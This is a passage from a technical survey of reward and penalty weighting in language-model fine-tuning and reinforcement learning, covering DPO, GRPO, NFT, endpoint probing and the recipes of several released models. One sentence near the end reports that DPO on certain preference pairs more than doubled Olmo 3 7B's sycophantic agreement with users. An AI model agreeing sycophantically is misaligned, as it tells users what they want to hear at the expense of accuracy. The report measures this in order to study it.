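Without the taper, repeated penalties eventually reduce an answer's probability exponentially. Huo and colleagues prove that with the taper, the probability falls only as a power of the number of steps, although the penalty never stops completely. For example, when $\lambda/c=1$, halving the probability of an already remote answer takes about as many more steps as training has already taken on it.

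They also analyse the balance between reward mass and penalty mass, and find the same threshold as Arnal and colleagues. When rewards outweigh penalties, training can settle at a point beyond what rewards alone would reach, and the penalties determine how far beyond. When the two are equal, the model drifts without settling, and when penalties outweigh rewards, there is no stable point.

A simulation with continuous actions tested which penalties cause collapse by removing some of them. Removing the penalties on actions far from the current policy prevented collapses, but removing those on nearby actions hardly reduced them. In that simulation, the update from a penalty grows without limit as the action becomes more distant. In a language model, the push on a token's logit never exceeds 1, so the danger comes from the push continuing over many updates and is probably milder.

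For their language test, Huo and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of correct and incorrect solutions that stayed fixed throughout training.

| Treatment of wrong answers | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| Removed (positive-only training) | 14.0 |
| One reduced weight for all | 14.2 |
| Reciprocal taper, linear | 13.6 |
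| Reciprocal taper, quadratic | 14.5 |
| Exponential taper | 15.7 |

Reducing the weight on all rejected examples equally added almost nothing to the score from positive-only training, while the exponential taper added 1.7 points. Each figure comes from the best setting in a sweep with two random seeds, so the smaller differences mean little. In a separate comparison, AsymRE and a variant of TOPR both scored 14.4, and DPO scored 8.5. The TOPR variant estimated its reference model during training instead of using the actual sampling model, so the result doesn't show that the new taper beats the original TOPR. DPO produced valid expressions only 66% of the time, while the other methods stayed above 99%.

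### Wrong answers from a teacher

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, took their answers from a different model altogether. Developers often train a small model on reasoning traces written by a large one and throw away the traces that end in a wrong answer. Their method, reinforcement distillation (REDI), first runs SFT on correct traces. A second stage then adds the wrong ones, with the loss

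$$\mathcal L_{\text{REDI}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $y_w$ is a correct trace, $y_l$ a wrong one, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives positive-only training, and $\alpha=1$ weights the two traces equally.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 131,000 traces in this way scored 83.1% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. It did better than models trained with SFT on correct traces alone or with SFT followed by DPO. It also matched or beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples. With $\alpha$ below 1, rewards are weighted more heavily than penalties, as they are with a lowered baseline. But the penalty never fades and the loss has no lower bound, so the method depends on the choice of $\alpha$ and on when training stops.

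Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, avoids a reversed loss. It starts from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has solve rate $p$, then

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^++(1-p)\,\pi^-$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of its right answers and $\pi^-$ that of its wrong ones. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, stands in for $\pi^+$, which fixes what $\pi^-$ must be. Training then makes the right answers likely under $\pi^+$ and the wrong ones likely under $\pi^-$. With $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, the loss on a wrong answer is

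$$-\log\frac{1-p\,\rho}{1-p}$$

Lowering this loss lowers the model's probability of the wrong answer. The loss has a floor of $\log(1-p)$, which it approaches as $\rho$ approaches zero. At the first step, a wrong answer's gradient has a weight of $p/(1-p)$ and a right answer's has a weight of 1, which makes the two masses equal. If the trainer also multiplies each prompt's loss by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, the weights at $p=0.25$ are 1.73 for a right answer and 0.58 for a wrong one, the same as in GRPO. This method and GRPO then differ only once the model has moved away from the one that wrote the answers.

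In maths experiments with 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, NFT clearly improved on fine-tuning with correct answers alone and matched or beat GRPO and DAPO. It adds to GRPO a specific way of reducing the penalty for a wrong answer as the model becomes less likely to give it. The table compares how much of the initial penalty remains when the wrong answer is one token long.

| Method | Probability unchanged | A tenth of its old value | A hundredth |
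|---|---|---|---|
| AsymRE and REDI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$, preferred response unchanged | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| TOPR | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| NFT, $p=0.25$ | 100% | 8% | 0.8% |

The two methods whose penalties never fade both rely on rewards being heavier than penalties. TOPR did best with much heavier penalties, which its cap makes safe. Published advice on the best ratio of rewards to penalties is therefore hard to apply without knowing how quickly the penalty fades.

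### Two studies from 2024

Before most of this work, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared many training methods in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They concluded that methods that sample from the current model or lower the probability of some responses generally beat methods that only raise the probability of stored responses. Their explanation was that SFT lowers the probability of bad responses only as a side effect, while a penalty quickly lowers the probability of specific ones. They also found that sampling from the current model and penalizing responses complement each other.

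The results for TOPR, REDI and NFT confirm that penalties can improve on positive-only training, even with stored answers. According to the later work, however, the penalty must either fade or stay lighter than the reward when there are no fresh samples, as the seven collapsed Llama runs show. DPO, the best-known method with such a penalty, did reasonably well after one pass over GSM8K answers but fell below its starting level when Huo and colleagues reused a fixed bank of Countdown answers.

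Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked which part of a wrong answer to penalise, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*. They estimated the value of each step by having the model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. If the success rate is 60% after the second step and 10% after the third, the third step has an advantage of −0.5 and is penalised. Training with these step-level penalties performed about as well as training on right answers alone with eight times as much synthetic data. Training only on the model's own right answers could reinforce irrelevant steps in them, and more such data sometimes made results worse.

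The eightfold figure from Setlur and colleagues applies to their maths datasets and positive-only baseline, and is not a general measure of how useful wrong answers are relative to right ones. Their broader point has held up well, since Pala and colleagues also found that aiming the penalty at influential tokens improved results. However, Setlur and colleagues' claim that step-level credit is crucial now looks too strong, because two later studies improved models by penalising whole answers. Zhu and colleagues used answers sampled during training, and Le Roux and colleagues used answers from a single stored batch.

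## Measurements of each signal's part during training

Comparing finished models can show that penalties improved the result, but not when they helped or whether they reinforced or opposed the effect of the rewards. A few researchers have therefore measured the reward and penalty parts of the update separately at different points in a single training run.

### Endpoint probing

Wang and colleagues introduced a method called endpoint probing in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (2025), and the 2026 version adds unlearning and GRPO. They train a model to the end and have it answer a set of prompts by always choosing the most likely token. Then they return to checkpoints saved during training and measure whether each part of the loss was moving the model towards those answers.

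Let $\mathcal L_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-probability of the final answers. At checkpoint $t$, the score of a loss $\mathcal L$ is

$$\delta_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t)$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $\mathcal L_{\text{end}}$ by about $\eta\,\delta_t$, so the step makes the final answers more likely when the score is positive and less likely when it is negative. Since gradients add, the score of the whole loss is the sum of the scores of its positive and negative parts.

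The earlier four-token example shows how a penalty's score can change during training. Suppose B is the preferred answer and D the rejected one in the training data, and the final model answers B. At the start, A has a probability of 0.60 and B of 0.30. If the logits are the parameters, reinforcing B scores +0.86, while penalising D scores −0.15 because squeezing mostly raises A's probability. Once A and B have swapped probabilities, reinforcing B scores +0.26 and penalising D scores +0.15, so the penalty now helps even though the data are the same.

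### Steering in DPO, opposition in PPO

The main runs used Pythia-2.8B, which went through SFT and then DPO or PPO on UltraFeedback. The final answers were to prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, which the model had not trained on. Wang and colleagues computed scores every 1,000 steps for DPO and every 400 for PPO.

In unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), the penalty moved the model steadily towards its endpoint. The method partly guarantees this result, because penalties are the only training signal and so must move the model towards its endpoint on average. The steadiness is more informative, since the model could have reached the same endpoint by an indirect path.

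DPO as a whole also scored positive throughout training, but its two parts reversed their effects. At first, the preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the penalties on rejected responses moved it away from them. The penalties began to help from around step 3,500, and the preferred responses began to move the model away from its final answers after about step 5,500. Shrinking gradients don't explain the reversal, because the two parts stayed within the same order of magnitude and the positive one remained larger.

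Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the preferred responses. Their evidence is that the roles didn't swap when they used final answers to the training prompts instead of unfamiliar prompts. The roles did swap in online DPO, which uses newly generated pairs, so outdated pairs can't be the whole cause. They point to squeezing, as in the example above, to explain why the penalties became more useful. But squeezing alone doesn't explain why the roles didn't swap on the training prompts.

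When DPO began without SFT, the preferred responses dominated and the penalties had little influence on the final answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that SFT lets the model fit the preferred responses quickly, after which the penalties can dominate.

Under PPO, the total score stayed slightly below zero. The positive part kept moving the model towards its final answers, while the negative part kept moving it away from them. The two parts also opposed each other under GRPO, and PPO and DPO behaved similarly on Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues interpret the penalties in PPO and GRPO as a source of exploration, which stops the model from settling on the first answers that earn a good reward.

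The earlier equality between rewards and penalties holds only for right-or-wrong rewards and samples from the model's full distribution, so this result does not contradict it. In the PPO runs, a reward model gave graded scores, and the sampler left out the least likely tokens, which held up to 10% of the probability.

That sampling rule could produce some of the opposition by itself. In the four-token example, it would keep only A and B. Reinforcing the average output under this rule, regardless of quality, scores +0.02 towards A, the model's first choice, and penalising that output scores −0.02. The final answers are the final model's first choices, so reinforcing almost any typical sample may help reach them. Penalties can then score negative without causing any useful exploration.

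### Where the score can mislead

The score is a first-order estimate, so it ignores how the gradient changes during the step. Wang and colleagues prove that its sign is correct for a plain gradient step whenever

$$|\delta_t|>\frac{H\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|^2$$

where $H$ limits how fast the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{end}}$ can change. Scores near zero, such as PPO's totals, are therefore the least reliable. The models also trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and Wang and colleagues say that predicting one of its steps would require replacing the loss gradient with the optimiser's own update.

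Under plain gradient descent, the scores along the whole run, each multiplied by the learning rate, should add up to roughly the total fall in $\mathcal L_{\text{end}}$. If PPO's negative totals persist throughout the run, the final answers must have become less likely than they were at the start. That could happen if PPO made the model's output more varied, but it could also mean that the probe missed some of what changed the model.

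The DPO result depends on leaving out a small minority of batches with unusually large gradients, which changed the scores considerably when included. Wang and colleagues left them out to imitate gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update. But clipping keeps the update's direction, so these batches still influenced the trained model. The scores may also miss changes between checkpoints, and the proof that a score stays representative between checkpoints relies on conditions that Wang and colleagues do not claim their runs met.

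The endpoint may also be a bad model. If a model collapsed into repeating one word, the updates that caused the collapse would score positive because they moved the model toward that endpoint. To find out whether a part of the loss is useful, researchers have to change it and test the resulting model.

### Removing one part

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training signal at the stages when those parts had opposed the final answers. In one DPO run, they dropped the penalties during the first 3,000 steps. In another, they continued from the checkpoint at step 6,000 without the preferred responses. They measured the win rate, which is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

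Both changes lowered the win rate. For PPO, the researchers ranked tokens by the absolute size of their advantage and removed either the top or the middle third. The top third consisted mostly of penalised tokens and had opposed the final answers most strongly, but removing it made the model worse. Removing the middle third, where advantages were positive on average, made training unstable.

A negative score is therefore a poor reason to drop part of the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the parts with negative scores act as regularisers, which keep the model from fitting its current targets too closely. The result of the late DPO test also has a simpler explanation, because the test left the model with only penalties on stored text.

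### Changing the weights during training

They then tried to control the balance over time. Controlled DPO (cDPO) has the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((1-\lambda)\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\lambda\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps. Training starts with preferred responses alone. At $\lambda=0.5$ the loss is ordinary DPO with half the usual $\beta$, and at $\lambda=1$ it is NPO, apart from a constant factor. The first phase brought only limited gains, and performance improved further as the penalties came in. It usually fell again as $\lambda$ approached 1, so the best models came from before the penalties had taken over completely.

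Controlled PPO (cPPO) reduces the weight of tokens whose advantages rank in the top or middle third by size. Reducing the weight of the top third worked better. Hybrid PPO (hPPO) alternates between full penalties and slightly weaker ones. The table shows win rates averaged over five runs.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 72.1 | 67.7 |
| cDPO | 79.9 | 87.9 | 69.5 |
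| PPO | 56.0 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| cPPO | 57.8 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| hPPO | 56.9 | 61.2 | 57.0 |

Most of the gains are between one and five points. The exception is cDPO's gain of 15.8 points on Qwen. Ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline there, because its learning rate was 100 times the rate on Pythia and its batches were 16 times as large. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.34, but that doesn't include the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts.

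hPPO's four-point gain on Qwen is also puzzling, because the example settings for that model seem too mild to explain it. They weakened the penalties by at most 1%, and only part of the time. Weakening the penalties by 50%, or for 400 consecutive steps, made results worse.

Researchers have tried a similar order in reinforcement learning. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2025) argues that mixing rewards and penalties early in training gives the model ambiguous signals. Its method, CAPO, begins with answers that have positive advantages and later adds those with negative ones. Because CAPO keeps the positive answers in the second phase, it avoids the final phase of penalties alone that hurt cDPO.

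Zhu and colleagues suggested the reverse, a penalty-only warm-up. Their models could already solve many of the training problems, whereas a model that rarely answers well may need positive examples first. Both proposals could therefore be right for different starting models, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

### Angles between gradients

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares each part of a GRPO update with the whole update. In each layer of the model, a part's gradient is a matrix. The study measures how closely the 128 strongest input directions of that matrix match those of the full gradient. The mean angle between the two sets is 0° if they span the same space and 90° if they are perpendicular.

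| Part of the gradient | Size relative to full gradient | Mean angle to full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with positive advantage | 122% | 40.5° |
| Answers with negative advantage | 92% | 28.0° |
| Tokens with probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
| Tokens with probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |

The gradient from penalised answers is somewhat smaller than the gradient from reinforced answers, but it aligns better with the full update. The study concludes that correcting errors contributes more to learning than reinforcing good answers.

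However, the angle ignores sign. A gradient and its opposite have the same strongest directions, so the angle between them is 0°. A small angle shows that a part of the update acts along the same directions as the whole, but the part could push the opposite way along them.

The published gradient sizes suggest that the choice of angle measure matters. The rewarded and penalised gradients are 1.22 and 0.92 times the size of the full gradient. If they add up to the full gradient, they must partly oppose each other, at an angle of about 127°. The ordinary angle to the full gradient would then be about 48° for the rewarded part and 79° for the penalised part, which reverses the ranking given by the subspace angle. The two measures can disagree because the subspace angle gives all 128 directions equal weight, regardless of their strength. The calculation would not hold if the study had rescaled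 each part separately.

*BPPO* (2026) measured the similarity between the gradients of individual answers in GRPO training. Two answers to the same prompt had similar gradients if both were right or both were wrong, while a right and a wrong answer had low, negative similarity. How to interpret the negative similarity depends on whether the gradients include the sign of the advantage. If they don't, the equality predicts it, since the mean scores of right and wrong answers point in opposite directions. If they do, the updates from rewards and penalties would oppose each other.

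Even if the measure took account of sign, closer alignment with the full gradient would not show that a part was more useful. The unlikely tokens in the table align with the full gradient as closely as the penalised answers do, but the same study cites work by Zhihe Yang and colleagues in which training only on unlikely tokens was slow and gave worse results. The full gradient is also an imperfect standard. By the same angle measure, the usual clipped update differed by 47.4° from one computed on-policy, although the two were almost the same size.

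Alignment has a clearer meaning when it is measured against the true gradient of the objective. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, plain gradient steps of equal length bring more immediate benefit the better they align with that gradient. This does not apply to updates that deliberately depart from the gradient, such as steps rescaled by Adam or updates meant to encourage exploration, an effect Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties.

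## What published training recipes do

Some developers of released models publish how they balanced rewards and penalties. A released model is good evidence that its recipe runs at scale without collapsing, but weaker evidence that the weighting produced the gain, because developers usually change the data, the loss and the training software together. In *Olmo 3* (2025), on its open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute for AI acknowledges that reinforcement learning runs took so long and cost so much that its developers could not test every choice of dataset and algorithm.

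### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Two large open models of 2024 used versions of DPO that guard against likelihood displacement. For Llama 3, Meta left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the loss for both responses (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Preferred and rejected responses share these tokens, so the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time, and Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added an SFT term on the preferred response, with a coefficient of 0.2, to keep its log-probability from falling.

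The effect of a 0.2 coefficient depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probability over tokens. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, summing gives the preferred response five times the gradient weight of the rejected one, while averaging over 200 tokens gives it only 2% more.

The best isolated test of an SFT term comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which trained a model on right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 73.1% with the term and much lower without it. Running SFT first did not replace the term, because the preferred solutions then lost probability even faster under plain DPO. SFT alone also raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones. However, Cho and colleagues found that an SFT term slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy when they trained a small model on general preference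 data, so the benefit may not carry over to other preference pairs.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that judges other models' answers, uses the same term with a coefficient of 1. The model's developers tried 0.5 and 1 in their search, but not 0.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes displacement in NVIDIA's own DPO training, where the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses both fell steadily, even when the preferred ones were good. NVIDIA added an SFT loss on the preferred responses and used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality preferred responses.

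NVIDIA also developed a second loss, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). DPO keeps widening the gap between two responses however close they are in quality, so the model can unlearn a good answer that narrowly lost. RPO instead trains the model to match the gap to the difference in reward-model scores, so the target gap is small when the two scores are close. NVIDIA used DPO and RPO in successive rounds of one recipe, so it isn't possible to tell from the finished model what each change contributed.

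### Olmo 3's preference pairs

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute built preference pairs using Geng and colleagues' method. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The most direct test started from a 7B model that had already learned to reason at length and used the same preferred responses in two ways.

| Training | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
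| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on preferred responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

The developers suspect that SFT failed because the preferred responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen. Yet Qwen3 32B, which wrote those responses, outscores the starting model on all ten benchmarks, so DPO was not improving the model with answers from a weaker one. The two methods also differ in more than their use of rejected responses. DPO holds the model near its reference, and in the final 7B recipe its learning rate was about 600 times smaller than the SFT rate. If the further SFT ran at anything like the usual rate, it could have damaged the model far more than DPO could.

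A second series of tests, on the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, comes closer to isolating the effect of the rejected response. The developers first updated an older method in which GPT ranks responses from many models. The update brought no gain, probably because the newer models were all good, so the two responses in a pair hardly differed. The developers then deliberately made the rejected responses worse.

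| Preference data | Average of 9 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| GPT-ranked, newer models | 55.4 |
| Same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and GPT-ranked pairs | 60.4 |

Choosing the worst response as the rejected one added 1.1 points. Pan and colleagues found effects of about this size when they varied the rejected tier, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Based on the published spread of repeated evaluations, noise in the average should be around a quarter of a point, excluding variation between training runs. The large gain from combining the two kinds of pair comes mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, which rose by 17.4 points over the Qwen3 pairs alone. The other eight benchmarks rose by about one point on average.

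Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate, and trained for one epoch.

After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 7B model averaged 71.9 when it started from SFT alone and 74.1 when it started from SFT followed by DPO, with one run each. The DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model but solved more AIME problems within 32 attempts, so entropy was again a poor guide to pass@k.

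### Reusing the same pairs

Later work with the Qwen3 pairs gives mixed results. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs converged but left the model less accurate than it was after SFT. The developers traced the problem to load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. The top expert differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning. The pairs stayed the same throughout, so a developer who stopped after the first run could have blamed the rejected responses for a routing problem.

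In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs from the same two Qwen3 models changed average benchmark scores by less than 1% in several comparisons, including one on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A wide gap between the two models that generate the pairs evidently doesn't produce large gains for every starting model and training setup.

Training on the pairs can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-ranked pairs alone. The benchmarks in the tables above mostly measure reasoning, knowledge and instruction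 following, so they could easily miss such a change.

### Clipping rewards and penalties differently

For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 uses GRPO with several changes from DAPO. One sets the upper clipping limit at 0.272, above the lower limit of 0.2. In the earlier example, rewards alone could then raise the solve rate from 0.25 to 0.32 instead of 0.30, while penalties alone could still raise it to 0.40.

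In the runs for the reasoning models, the effect was probably small. Each batch was used for only one update, so the limits could matter only to the extent that the answers came from an earlier version of the model, at most one step behind in the 7B run and eight in the 32B run. The developers introduced the higher limit along with six other changes and did not publish a test of it alone. They did test one of the other changes, which refills each batch after discarding groups whose answers all earned the same reward, and found that it made training more stable.

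The developers also reversed DAPO's choice to exclude answers that hit the length limit from the loss. Excluding them meant that unfinished answers went unpenalized, so the model's answers grew longer on average. It also made batch sizes vary, which made training less stable. The revised run reached a higher score, but the developers had also raised the length limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and fixed minor errors in the loss.

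In a control experiment, random rewards did not improve Olmo 3's base model on any benchmark, although they did improve Qwen2.5-Math in experiments by Shao and colleagues. The Olmo model's gains under accurate rewards are therefore more likely to depend on which answers were right. The control does not separate what the model learned from successes from what it learned from failures.

### Dropping stale penalties in DeepSeek-V3.2

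The clearest decision about penalties in a large released model is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek uses each large batch of answers for several updates. It drops an answer from the policy loss if the advantage is negative and the average

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

exceeds a threshold. The average is positive when the answer has become less likely since the model wrote it. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, training would stop penalising an answer once its typical token had lost about 5% of its probability. Answers with positive advantages stay in the loss however far they have drifted.

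DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it no longer tends to make can mislead or destabilise it. TOPR is based on a similar idea, but its penalty can vanish too soon in long answers. DeepSeek avoids this by averaging over tokens, but its penalty cuts off abruptly.

The rule also increases the relative weight of rewarded answers. DeepSeek subtracts the group's mean reward, so the two masses start out equal. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, dropping two of the six wrong ones would raise the sign balance from 1 to 1.5. AsymRE gets a similar effect by lowering the baseline, but applies the change to every answer, fresh or stale.

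DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that the rule improved stability in some cases that would otherwise have been unstable. It introduced the rule alongside three other stabilising measures. One corrects an estimate of the KL penalty that had put no limit on how strongly very unlikely tokens were pushed up. Stale penalties push the same kind of tokens down, so the two changes could easily affect each other's results. DeepSeek singles out a different measure, keeping the same expert routing in sampling and training, as crucial for stability.

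### Heavier penalties at JD

JD, a Chinese online retailer, went the other way. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, describe a method that makes penalties heavier than rewards on every prompt. Right answers earn a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the advantage is

$$A(y)=\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2}}-\mathbf 1[r(y)<0]$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta=2$ damps the first part. The second part takes a further 1 from every wrong answer, so an all-wrong group still produces penalties. An all-right group produces no update.

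At a solve rate of 0.25, a right answer has an advantage of 0.69 and a wrong one −1.23, which gives a sign balance of 0.19. At a solve rate of 0.75, the balance is 0.41. This method leaves much more weight on rare successes than the method of Zhu and colleagues does. The difference between the right-answer and wrong-answer advantages stays between 1.89 and 2 at every solve rate, so on average this method should update the model almost exactly as plain REINFORCE does. Any benefit over REINFORCE has to come from sampling noise, clipping or Adam.

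On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 77.2 on MATH at pass@1 and 96.6 at pass@256, compared with 76.2 and 94.7 for GRPO. But GRPO used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, and the new method used none. When Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.001 to their method, it scored 76.3 and 96.3. Most of the lead at pass@1 may therefore come from removing the KL penalty, while the lead at pass@256 looks more like an effect of the weighting. Performance declined when training without a KL penalty continued for hundreds of steps, as it did with penalties alone.

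JD applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model that labels products as irrelevant, partially relevant or fully relevant to a search. The model trained on 90,000 examples labelled by people, and the table gives results on 20,000 others. The first column of figures is the share of products the model labelled fully relevant that people had judged irrelevant.

| Training | Irrelevant products let through | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
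|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.2% | 78.0 | 84.2 |
| GRPO | 5.8% | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| JD's method | 5.4% | 80.5 | 85.0 |

GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. The additional 0.3 points at pass@1 are about as large as the standard error of a single score. Pass@4 is a weak measure of reasoning when there are only three labels, because random guessing would find the right one within four attempts 80% of the time.

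The large model is too slow to label products during a live search, so JD had it relabel 40 million pairs of searches and products, then trained a small model on those labels. In a two-day test on live traffic, the new small model raised clicks per impression by 0.22%, advertising revenue per thousand impressions by 0.50% and the value of goods sold by 0.21%. Xu and colleagues published no margins of error for these gains. They compared the new model only with JD's existing system, not with a small model trained on labels from a model trained with GRPO. The test therefore supports relabelling the data with a better model, but it doesn't show whether the heavier penalties contributed to the gains.

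### Where the recipes agree

None of these developers relies on only one signal. For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 start from equal total weight on rewarded and penalized responses, although Zhu, Tang, Decugis and their colleagues all recommend heavier penalties in at least some settings. Neither developer published a comparison with heavier penalties, so their choice may reflect the convenience of subtracting the mean reward as much as any evidence for equal weighting.

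The dispute over the quality of preference pairs has also had little effect on practice. Olmo 3's pairs, like LLM-jp-4's, have both strong preferred responses and a wide quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. Olmo 3's developers filtered only the preferred responses because they thought an error in a rejected response might add useful contrast.

The recipes agree more on which text to protect from the penalty. Meta exempted tokens that both responses share, NVIDIA softened the penalty on good answers that narrowly lost, and DeepSeek stopped penalising mistakes the model had become less likely to make. Olmo 3's developers avoided penalising good answers by choosing bad ones to reject. This risks squeezing, because a 0.6B model wrote the rejected responses and the 7B or 32B model being trained may rarely write such text. A very low learning rate and a single pass through the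 pairs probably limit the damage, but no published Olmo 3 test varies how likely the rejected responses were while holding their quality fixed.
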